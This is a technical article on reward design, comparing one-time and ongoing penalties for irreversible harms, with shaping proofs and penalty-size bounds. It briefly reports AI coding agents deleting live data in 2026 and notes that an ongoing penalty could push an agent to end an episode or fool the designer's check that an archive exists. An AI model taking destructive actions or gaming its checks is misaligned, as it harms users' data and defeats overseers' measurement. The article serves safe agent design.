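# One-time versus ongoing penalties for irreversible harms in reward design

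## The two ways to charge for a permanent harm

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. Over many trials, the training procedure shifts the agent towards behaviour that earns higher scores, so the designer has to include a penalty in the score for anything the agent should avoid. Most bad outcomes are temporary, such as a slow reply followed by a fast one, but some are permanent. The designer can penalise a permanent harm once, when it happens, or at every later step. Courts face a similar choice when they decide whether to award an injured person a single sum or a series of instalments.

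### The terms

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and acts once an hour, so each hour is a step. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what can happen next, such as how full the disks are and which files exist. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, say 1 for an hour in which the servers answered every request. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, so ten such hours give a return of 10. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, for instance "clear old logs when a disk is 90% full". *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy more generally as a map from each state to a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Expected return therefore ranks policies, and two reward functions that produce the same ranking have the same best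 policy.

A reward usually counts for less the later it comes. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 due in two steps counts as 8.1 now. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. With the same γ, a reward of 1 on every step forever, starting now, adds up to 10.

The *horizon*, N, is the number of steps over which reward counts. If N = 10, the steps run from 0 to 9. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, after which the world returns to a starting state and the agent tries again. A simulated server room might return to the same disk image every ten hours. In training, a harm is "permanent" if nothing can undo it within the episode. A file that the agent destroys in hour 3 stays lost until the next episode starts, which represents permanent loss in a real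 server room that has no reset.

An *absorbing state* is a state, or a set of states, that the world cannot leave once it enters. Suppose the agent erases the only copy of an archive in hour 3. Every state from hour 4 onwards lacks the archive, so the set of states without it is absorbing. No single state in that set is absorbing, because the servers keep running and the disks keep filling and emptying.

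### What makes a harm irreversible

Current agents sometimes destroy data, which is a useful example because it is often unclear whether the loss is permanent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an ordinary request such as "clean the folder" can hide a command that deletes data. OpenAI's coding models had been more likely to try such commands when they encountered a user's edits, so the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that cause data loss.

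In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be undone exactly by deleting it. Booking a ticket can't be undone exactly, but the agent can cancel and pay a fee, which leaves things in an acceptable state. An action is irreversible when no such compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, such as deleting unique data without a backup. They argue that a better planner does not help after the fact, because the limit lies in what the agent has already done to the world.

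A backup alone does not make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

- somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full;
- the agent can already write that state back without another person's intervention;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A leaked document fails the last requirement no matter how many backups exist. In the file experiments, restoring the saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased any work someone else had done on the file after the agent's edit.

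Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on whose help is counted, as two incidents from 2026 show. In April a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, together with its backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's founder was rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails until the hosting firm, which keeps its own disaster backups, restored the data. Neither the agent nor its owner could undo the deletion, but a third party could. In October Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described a Swedish production in which the backup system had failed and only the raw footage survived. (The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI.) The edit was permanently lost, but the producers could cut the season again from the footage.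 Under Zhai and colleagues' scheme, the deletion looks more like an expensive compensable action than an irreversible one.

Research on robots often defines irreversibility by what the agent can undo on its own. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls a state irreversible if the agent cannot get out of it unaided, as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. This definition is too loose for a designer who wants to penalize a *permanent* harm, because a person can pick the object up in seconds. A stricter definition requires that neither the agent nor any help that will arrive during the task can restore the earlier state. The archive meets it if the agent erases the only copy and nobody can reconstruct the contents.

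### The harm and the point of no return

The harm can become unavoidable before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They call a state *irrecoverable* if no violation has occurred yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the "viability kernel" as the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. Irrecoverable states are outside this set, even though the agent has not failed yet. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if the agent is certain to reach an unsafe state within k steps whatever it does.

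In the server room, the agent might submit a purge job on step 3 to a storage system that locks the files, deletes them three hours later and doesn't allow cancellation. The archive exists until step 6, but nothing can save it after step 3, so the mistake that matters is submitting the job.

The charge should still come at step 6, when the archive disappears, because a designer can write a test for whether the archive exists. Listing all the states that make its loss inevitable would require knowing how every part of the storage system behaves. In Thomas and colleagues' approach, too, the engineer names the violations and nobody has to name the irrecoverable states. Charging at step 6 leaves a delay between the bad decision and the charge, which affects how large the charge has to be.

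### Charging once, or on every later step

Comparing the two penalties requires a fixed order of events. On step t, the agent observes the state, acts, and receives the reward for that step. The world then moves to the state of step t + 1. The harm occurs on the step when the world goes from having the archive to not having it.

A *one-time penalty* subtracts a positive amount, K, from the reward only on the step when the harm occurs. An *ongoing penalty* subtracts a positive amount, c, on every later step for as long as the harmed state lasts. K is an amount of reward, while c is an amount of reward per step. If the designer shortens the step from an hour to a minute without changing c, the agent loses sixty times as much reward for each hour the archive stays lost. The one-time penalty stays the same. The effect of an ongoing penalty also depends on the discount factor and the conditions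 that end an episode. Knox and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a publication leaves out either of these or the length of a step.

Researchers use both one-time and ongoing penalties. Massiani and colleagues subtract a penalty once, when the system reaches the failure set, and then move it to a sink state where nothing further happens. *ROSARL* (2023) likewise attaches a single penalty to reaching an unsafe terminal state, and in its worked example the steps after that have a reward of 0. Thomas and colleagues instead penalize every step, using an unsafe state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of −C each time, whatever the agent does. Xie and colleagues also penalize every step, with a reward slightly below the lowest the task can give.

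These papers apply the first penalty at different steps. Thomas and colleagues apply it on the step after the harm, as with c. Xie and colleagues begin one step earlier, on the transition into the irreversible state. Massiani and colleagues subtract their single penalty on the first step spent in the failure set, one step later than K. These differences amount to only one factor of γ or one extra penalty, but they are enough to make a formula from one paper wrong when applied to another.

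A larger difference is that in both papers with a charge on every step, the charge *replaces* the ordinary reward, so the agent has nothing left to earn. In the server room, an agent that has erased an archive still has servers to run, so it keeps receiving its ordinary rewards, with c subtracted from them.

### The archive example

Erasing the archive can increase the agent's reward in two ways. The freed space may let the agent finish a single overdue job, which brings a one-off gain g on the step of the erasure. Or it may make the servers faster from then on, which brings a gain b on every later step. If the reward includes no penalty for losing the archive, the policy that erases it scores higher in either case.

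In a numerical example of the one-off case, the episode has ten steps with no discounting (γ = 1), and ordinary work earns 1 per step. The agent erases the archive on step 3 for a gain of g = 4. The designer charges either a one-time penalty of K = 12 or an ongoing penalty of c = 2 per step.

| | Steps 0–2 | Step 3 | Steps 4–9 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive kept | 1 each | 1 | 1 each | 10 |
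| Erased, one-time penalty | 1 each | 1 + 4 − 12 = −7 | 1 each | 2 |
| Erased, ongoing cost | 1 each | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 − 2 = −1 each | 2 |

Both charges take 12 from the return, one as a single deduction and the other as six, and both give erasing a much lower return than keeping. Because training responds to returns, a designer who gets the same returns from either charge could use whichever is easier to program. In one idealised setting, the two charges give exactly the same return for every policy, and a short formula converts K into c. But the match in the table depends on the numbers used, and four things can break it.

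The first is discounting. With γ = 0.9, K still counts as 12 when valued from the step of the harm, while the six charges of 2 total only about 8.4. Whether this changes the balance between gain and charge depends on when the gain arrives. The one-time gain g arrives on the same step as K, and the ongoing gain b arrives on the same steps as c, so discounting shrinks gain and charge by the same proportion within each pair. If g is weighed against c, or b against K, the balance depends on γ.

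The total ongoing penalty also depends on how many steps remain. If the agent waits until step 8 to erase the archive, only step 9 is left, so a penalty of c = 2 per step adds up to 2, while the one-time penalty is still 12. Under the ongoing penalty, erasing the archive for a gain of g = 4 now raises the agent's total reward, even though the loss is just as permanent.

The penalty also depends on how the episode ends. Many training environments stop a run when something goes badly wrong. If this one stops as soon as the archive disappears, there are no later steps on which to subtract c, so the agent receives no penalty. If only the recording stopped and the task would have continued, the penalty would need to be calculated differently.

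The last difference is in what the agent has reason to do after the erasure. Under the one-time penalty, it receives 1 per step, as it would if the archive were intact. Under the ongoing penalty, it receives −1 per step. If it can shut the servers down and end the episode, it now has reason to do so, because zero is better than −1. It would also benefit from making the archive appear to exist again, if the designer's test can be fooled.

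## Converting a one-time penalty into an ongoing cost and back

In the archive example, K = 12 matched c = 2 only for an erasure on step 3. If the designer discounts rewards and the task never ends, the timing stops mattering, because the same endless series of charges follows the harm whenever it happens. The charges come one, two, three and more steps after the harm, so from the step of the harm they count as γc, γ²c, γ³c and so on. That series adds up to

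K = γc / (1 − γ)

A designer can convert a one-time penalty K into an ongoing cost c per step with c = K(1 − γ)/γ. If γ = 0.9 and the servers run forever, a one-time penalty of 12 equals an ongoing cost of about 1.33 per step, and an ongoing cost of 2 per step equals a one-time penalty of 18.

The same formula follows from a more general theorem about which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem takes longer to set out than the sum, but it also shows how converting the penalty affects learning and when the formula fails.

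### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's toy version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one back then give 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can get more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

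The remedy is to give every state a score and reward the agent for the *change* in score. The score is the *potential*, written Φ, and it can be any bounded function of the state. When the world moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The toy example has no discounting, and Φ rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal. Moving forward adds 3 to the reward and moving back subtracts 3, so a round trip still reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added these terms.

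Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that if the designer knows nothing more about the task, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number could make a suboptimal policy look best.

The proof of the first half needs only some cancelling. Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

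- Step 0 adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step 1 adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Step 2 adds, after discounting, γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Each step's negative term cancels the positive term from the step before. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards 0. Because Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts from s₀ has this same amount added to its return, so their ranking doesn't change.

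The cancellation happens within each run, so the agent does not need to observe the potential Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) rely on this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, where the agent saw only a small window of a grid while the training software computed Φ from the whole map. A designer could likewise base the archive penalty on a storage log that the agent never reads.

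### The ledger

An ongoing cost of c per step becomes a one-time penalty if the potential Φ is −c/(1 − γ) in every harmed state and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, a harmed state has a potential of −100.

| Step | Ongoing cost | Shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step before the harm | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| The step of the harm | 0 | 0.99 × (−100) − 0 = −99 | −99 |
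| First step after the harm | −1 | 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 | 0 |
| Every later step | −1 | 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 | 0 |

The last column is a one-time penalty of K = 99. The shaping term subtracts the whole ongoing cost on the step when the harm occurs, then adds c on every later step, which cancels the cost on that step. Subtracting the same term from a reward with a one-time penalty restores the ongoing cost.

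The general case works the same way. The step of the harm receives −γc/(1 − γ), and each later step receives −γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c. For c = 1 and three common discount factors:

| γ | Φ on harmed states | Step of the harm | Each later step | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | −9 + 10 = 1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | −100 | 0.99 × (−100) = −99 | −99 + 100 = 1 | 99 |
| 0.999 | −1,000 | 0.999 × (−1,000) = −999 | −999 + 1,000 = 1 | 999 |

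Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). This is the potential in the ledger, since c/(γ − 1) = −c/(1 − γ). They apply it to every state, whereas here it applies only inside the harmed set, so entering that set carries a penalty of K.

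The formula depends on when each penalty applies. If the ongoing cost starts on the same step as the harm, it includes one extra undiscounted term, so K becomes c/(1 − γ), or 100 instead of 99. K is also 100 if the ongoing cost and the one-time penalty both start on the step after the harm. Mixing these conventions changes K by about 1% when γ = 0.99, but when γ = 0.9 the two values of K are 10 and 9.

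The one-time penalty and the ongoing penalty each change which policy is best, as the designer intends. Only the difference between a matched pair has the form of potential-based shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids repeated rewards but can still change which runs score best, and that a bonus on every step can favour longer runs.

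### Why a different K is unsafe

Suppose γ = 0.99 and c = 1, but the designer thinks the equivalent one-time penalty of 99 is excessive and uses K = 50 instead. If the agent can choose with certainty whether to erase the archive, and erasing it never gains more than 20, keeping it is best under either penalty. But if erasing it gains 60 on the step of the harm, the ongoing cost makes erasing a net loss of 39, while K = 50 makes it a net gain of 10.

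*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short argument that a mismatch like this must change which policies are optimal for some task reward. If an added reward preserves the optimal policies for every task reward, it must do so when the task reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that zero reward, so every policy must also be optimal under the added reward alone. The added reward must therefore give every policy the same expected return. Replacing c = 1 with K = 50 fails this test, because it adds 49 (valued from the step of the harm) for a policy that erases the archive and nothing for one that keeps it.

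The argument also strengthens the original theorem. If the added reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, it preserves the full ranking of policies, not only the best one.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the converse by Ng and colleagues is easy to overstate. The converse shows that only potential-based additions are safe for *all* tasks, but other additions may still be safe for a particular task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment has additions that preserve the optimal policies without being potential-based. The K = 50 penalty with a maximum gain of 20 is a simple example. But to use it safely, the designer has to know the maximum gain, which the conversion formula doesn't require.

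### What stays the same and what changes

If every run starts with the archive intact, Φ(s₀) = 0 and the conversion doesn't change any policy's return or the ranking of policies. If a run starts with the archive already gone, the harm happened before the run, so the one-time penalty doesn't apply during it. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, every policy then scores 100 more under the one-time penalty than under the ongoing one, and the ranking is still the same.

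Klassen adds that the shift applies to every policy, not just the optimal one. A policy that falls 2 short of the best return from some state still falls 2 short after the conversion. This is reassuring, since training rarely finds the exact optimum.

The conversion does change the *value* of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards. Every harmed state has a value 100 lower under the ongoing cost than under the one-time penalty. Before the harm, the values are the same.

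The conversion also changes undiscounted totals, which can mislead anyone reading a training log. If the agent runs for 300 steps after the harm, the undiscounted charges sum to −300 under the ongoing cost and −99 under the one-time penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar encountered a version of this problem in some of their failed runs, where an episode that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The discounted return, which the agent was supposed to maximize, was still higher for reaching the goal.

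The course of learning can also differ sharply. In the same experiments, the agent had to cross a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. With a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The shaping did not make stepping into lava part of any optimal policy, but it gave the agent an immediate positive reward for doing so, because the step removed a negative potential. The paper had predicted more early deaths for this reason.

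### The conversion as a choice of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out how shaping affects a simple learner. Many learning algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, each of which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the entry for the state and action it just tried part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state.

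Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping term and starts with some table of estimates. The other receives no shaping and starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, so their estimates for state s always differ by Φ(s).

The proof works by induction. At the start neither table has changed, so their changes are equal. If the changes so far are equal, the unshaped learner's extra Φ(s′) in the next state and extra Φ(s) in the current one add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error. The shaped learner receives the same term as reward, so the next update is equal too.

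Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. Wiewiora concludes that the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided they choose according to differences between Q-values. The usual methods do this, such as picking the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally trying a random one.

For a permanent harm, this means that a learner with a one-time penalty and a table of zeros behaves like a learner with an ongoing cost whose estimates for harmed states start at −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the first updates are:

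| | One-time penalty, all estimates start at 0 | Ongoing cost, harmed states start at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the step of the harm | −99 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = −99 | 0 + 0.99 × (−100) − 0 = −99 |
| Error on the next step | 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 + 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 0 |

Switching from an ongoing cost to a one-time penalty therefore gives the learner the full penalty for the harm up front. With an ongoing cost, a learner whose value estimates start at zero has to discover that total from experience. The first time it erases the archive, its error on that step is 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0, so it learns nothing about the erasure. Its estimates for the harmed states fall only after it has spent time in them, and only then can a later erasure produce a negative error.

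The equivalence is exact for learners that store a separate number for each state and action. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks, to arbitrary learning rules, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates. Starting estimates matter a good deal even in simple cases. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which is the ideal choice. A learner whose estimates started at 0 soon found good routes, but learners that started at 1 or −1 had not settled after 100,000 training steps.

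### Other changes that preserve the ranking

Potential-based shaping is one entry in a longer list. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the ways a reward function can change without changing some result computed from it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then give a complete answer for the ranking of policies. In a given environment with a given γ, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

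- potential-based shaping with that γ;
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- "S′-redistribution", which means altering rewards for particular outcomes while keeping the average reward for each action in each state.

A designer who multiplies the penalty has to multiply the ordinary rewards by the same factor, because doubling K alone changes the task.

Redistribution lets a designer penalize risk instead of harm. Suppose a maintenance command destroys the archive one time in ten. A penalty of 99 when the archive is destroyed has the same average effect as a penalty of 9.9 every time the agent issues the command. But this equivalence depends on the one-in-ten rate. If the command destroys the archive one time in five after deployment, the average penalty should be 19.8, twice the fixed 9.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution under one set of probabilities does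 not guarantee anything about average rewards wherever the probabilities have changed.

If every run begins before the harm, the potential used in the penalty conversion is zero in all starting states. Skalse and colleagues show that such potentials leave the return of each complete run unchanged. The return of part of a run can still change. For example, a ten-step clip that starts after the archive is gone scores about −9.6 under the ongoing cost and 0 under the one-time penalty. The two rewards are therefore not interchangeable when scoring or comparing short clips, as some methods for learning a reward from human judgments do.

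### When the conversion holds

The conversion is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if the designer computes K with the same discount factor γ used in training. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping done with one γ can change the optimal policies under any other γ, however close, in every environment where actions affect what happens next. The worst case is as bad as their measure of distance between reward functions allows.

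If the designer converts with γ₁ but trains with γ₂, a residue of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) remains on every step. With c = 1, conversion at 0.99 and training at 0.999, the residue is −0.009 × (−100) = 0.9 per step from the harm onwards, which adds up to 900. This is the difference between the designer's K = 99 and the K = 999 needed for training at 0.999. An agent that could gain 200 by erasing the archive would keep the archive under the ongoing cost but erase it under the converted penalty. If training uses γ = 0.9 instead, the penalty is too large, with K = 99 eleven times the correct value.

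Some training methods do not discount every step equally. *PlatoLTL* (2026) discusses "eventual discounting", which applies γ only on steps that visit certain goal-related states. *PlatoLTL* requires ordinary discounting for the shaping term, because otherwise the terms do not cancel.

The proof requires γᵀΦ(s_T) to vanish, so the task must either have no last step or include a correction for it. In the 324-step episodes of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, with γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.04, so a potential of −100 would leave a discrepancy of about 4 in the return. For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the usual requirement that the potential be zero in every terminal state. Recent papers disagree about time limits. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero there, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it in place and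 accept the small remainder.

The designer may want to raise c partway through training. The guarantee can still hold, but Bahrpeyma says each step must subtract the potential in force when the agent left the old state and add the one in force when it arrived in the new state. If software that stores and reuses past steps updates the new state's potential but keeps the old state's original value, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the fixed-potential form, although the learner's reward then changes slightly after each update.

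The later rows of the ledger apply only if the world never leaves the harmed set. If somebody restores the archive after ten charges of c = 1, the ongoing cost has reduced the return by about 9.5, while the one-time penalty has reduced it by 99. Both figures are discounted to the step of the harm at γ = 0.99. The full shaping term would add back 100 on the step of the repair, but a plain one-time penalty would not.

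## Choosing the size of the penalty under discounting

The conversion formula gives the K that matches a given c, but the designer still has to choose the size of one of them. The penalty has to exceed whatever the agent can gain by causing the harm.

### Lasting gains and one-off gains

At the step of the erasure, a lasting gain of b per step is worth bγ/(1 − γ), and an ongoing penalty of c per step subtracts cγ/(1 − γ). The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, while one-off amounts don't change with γ.

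| | Worth at γ = 0.9 | Worth at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain, b = 2 per step | 18 | 198 |
| One-off gain, g = 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One-time penalty, K = 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ongoing cost, c = 3 per step | 27 | 297 |

If the gain is lasting, a one-time penalty of K = 100 is more than enough at γ = 0.9 but only about half of what the designer needs at γ = 0.99. An ongoing penalty of c = 3 deters the agent at every γ, because the agent loses 3 on every step on which it gains 2. If the gain is one-off, K = 100 deters the agent at every γ, while c = 3 is too small at γ = 0.9 and more than enough at γ = 0.99.

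The one-time penalty K stops deterring a lasting gain once γ exceeds K/(K + b), which is about 0.980 here. The ongoing cost starts to deter a one-off gain once γ exceeds g/(g + c), or about 0.930. Between those values, either penalty deters either gain. If an engineer raises γ from 0.95 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead, the same one-time penalty will therefore no longer deter lasting gains.

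An erasure might also bring both gains, worth a total of 58 at γ = 0.9 and 238 at γ = 0.99. A one-time penalty of K = 100 is then large enough only at γ = 0.9, and a per-step penalty of c = 3 only at γ = 0.99. A designer who doesn't know which γ the training will use can apply both penalties. If K is just above 40 and c is just above 2, the penalty on each step is larger than the gain on that step, so erasing is a net loss at every γ.

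How much this sensitivity matters depends on what γ represents. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes tasks that have a natural discount factor from tasks where the designer adds one for convenience. A natural discount factor can represent a preference for earlier rewards, or a probability of 1 − γ at each step that something outside the agent's control ends the task. If the company has a 1% chance of retiring the servers in any given hour, γ = 0.99 describes the task, and an ongoing penalty should depend on it. If the designer picked 0.99 because training ran smoothly, the size of the penalty depends on a choice made for reasons unrelated to the harm.

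### When the harm arrives late

So far, the gain and the penalty have started together, but in the purge-job example the penalty can start later. Suppose the storage system releases the archive's space as soon as it accepts the job but deletes the files T steps later. The agent gets its gain immediately, while the penalty, valued from the step of the decision, is multiplied by γᵀ, whether the designer applies it once or on every later step.

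With γ = 0.9 and a delay of ten steps, that factor is about 0.35. K = 100 then counts as 35, which no longer deters a one-off gain of 40. The ongoing cost of 3 counts as 9.4 in total, against 18 for the lasting gain of 2. Both of the pairings that held at every γ have failed. It doesn't take ten steps, either:

| | Delay that defeats it at γ = 0.9 | Delay that defeats it at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
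| K = 100 against a one-off gain of 40 | 9 steps | 92 steps |
| c = 3 against a lasting gain of 2 | 4 steps | 41 steps |

The designer can restore the penalty's original strength by dividing it by γᵀ, where T is the delay in steps. At γ = 0.9, this multiplies the penalty by 2.9 for a ten-step delay and by 194 for a fifty-step delay.

T in this calculation has to be the longest delay the agent can arrange. If the storage system lets the agent pick the deletion date, discounting gives it a reason to pick a late one. Massiani and colleagues make this point about physical systems, where a long time to failure usually means some controller can put off a failure it can no longer prevent. If there is no limit on the delay, no finite penalty of either kind is large enough for every case. Their analysis and that of Thomas and colleagues both assume a limit.

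Shrinking the penalty for a distant harm is sometimes correct. If γ is the actual probability that the task continues at each step, a harm fifty steps away at γ = 0.9 has only a 0.5% chance of happening before the task ends, and the agent should give it little weight. If γ is only a training setting, the archive will certainly be lost, but the agent has almost no incentive to prevent it.

### Two bounds for a designer who doesn't know the gains

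A designer can rarely list every way the agent might profit from a harm. The range of the ordinary reward is much easier to find, and both teams derive a sufficient penalty from it, assuming that each action's outcome is certain.

Thomas and colleagues compare the best result of an unsafe action with the worst result of staying safe. Let the reward lie between r_min and r_max, and let the violation come at most H steps after the unsafe action. At best, that action brings r_max on each of those H steps and −C on every step afterwards, which adds up to

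[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

Staying safe brings at least r_min on every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. Safety is the better choice in every case if the second sum is larger than the first. Rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Massiani and colleagues ask the same question about a single penalty p that the agent receives on reaching the failure set. They call a value function *safe* if every policy that is optimal under it avoids failure wherever possible and does as well on the task as any policy that avoids failure. They prove that if the time to failure is bounded, some finite penalty produces a safe value function, and so does every larger one. Their proof uses the fact that a penalty is large enough if it makes the best return from leaving the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, lower than the worst return from staying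 inside.

Their general threshold contains the actual returns of safe behaviour. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, it becomes

p > [(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γᵀ

The first term in the square brackets is the most the agent can earn from the moment failure becomes unavoidable up to and including the step of the failure. The 1/γ term allows for an extra reward on the step when the agent leaves the kernel. Dividing by γᵀ makes up for the delay and makes the threshold grow so fast. In continuous time, the factor 1/γᵀ becomes e^(T/τ), where τ is the agent's time scale and γ = e^(−1/τ). A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a τ of about 9.5 steps.

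For rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds come to:

| γ | Delay | Per-step bound C | The same as a lump, C/(1 − γ) | One-time bound p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.9 | 19 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 50 steps | 193 | 1,930 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 0.65 | 65 | 68 |

The lump is C/(1 − γ) because both penalties start on the first harmed step.

The remaining gap between the last two columns comes from timing, not from whether the agent is penalized once or repeatedly. Thomas and colleagues define H as the time from an *irrecoverable state* to the violation, but in their proof they count it from the action that leads into that state, one step earlier. Massiani and colleagues count that step separately. Adding it to H, which gives H = 11 and H = 51, raises the per-step lumps at γ = 0.9 to 21.9 and 2,146, each exactly 1 below the one-time bound. That difference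 of 1 is the ordinary reward on the failure step, which the agent keeps in one framework and loses in the other. A designer who measures H from the irrecoverable state should therefore add one before using the per-step formula.

Neither bound fits the server room as it stands, because the agent goes on earning there after the archive is gone. Massiani and colleagues remark that their result extends to such cases with a higher threshold, since discounting limits what the agent can still earn. The same worst-case reasoning gives a short formula. At most, the purge raises the reward from r_min to r_max on every step from the decision onwards, a gain of (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). The penalties must then satisfy

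K > (r_max − r_min) / [(1 − γ)γᵀ]  and  c > (r_max − r_min)/γᵀ⁺¹

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, K must exceed 29 for a ten-step delay and 1,940 for a fifty-step delay. The corresponding minimums for c are 3.2 and 216.

Raising γ to 0.99 increases the one-time penalty for the short delay to 111 and reduces the one for the long delay to 165. A higher γ preserves more of a delayed penalty, but it also makes a lasting gain worth more. The required K is smallest when γ = T/(T + 1), which is about 0.91 for a delay of ten steps and 0.98 for fifty. The required c always falls as γ rises.

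All of these figures are conservative, because they cover the case where an agent earns nothing while it behaves well and the maximum reward once it has decided to destroy the archive. If the designer can show that the purge never adds more than 0.2 to the reward per step, the server-room thresholds fall to a fifth of the values given.

### How the task reward moves the threshold

Massiani and colleagues work through an example in which they can solve for the exact threshold. A robot drives along a shelf, getting −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the safe far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling off the ledge. When it hits the floor, it breaks and receives the penalty. The reward is deliberately designed so that, without a penalty, a robot near the ledge does best by jumping.

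In their plots, the robot takes 5 units of time to cross the shelf and 1 to fall. Without discounting, a robot at the ledge would lose 5 by driving to safety and gain 1 by falling, so the penalty would have to exceed 6. With discounting, their formula gives a threshold of about 5.4 for τ = 10, 4.4 for τ = 1 and 59 for τ = 0.2. The threshold is high at τ = 0.2 because a very short-sighted robot gives little weight to the penalty for hitting the floor. It is higher at τ = 10 than at τ = 1 because a far-sighted robot, though it gives the penalty more weight, also gives nearly full weight to the unpleasant drive to safety. Lengthening the fall has a much larger effect than either of these. At τ = 1, increasing it from 1 to 5 units raises the threshold from 4.4 to about 295.

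Their other example is a simplified satellite that must hold a position of 10 and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6, so a penalty five steps away keeps only 8% of its size. They kept the satellite and the failures fixed and changed only the task reward:

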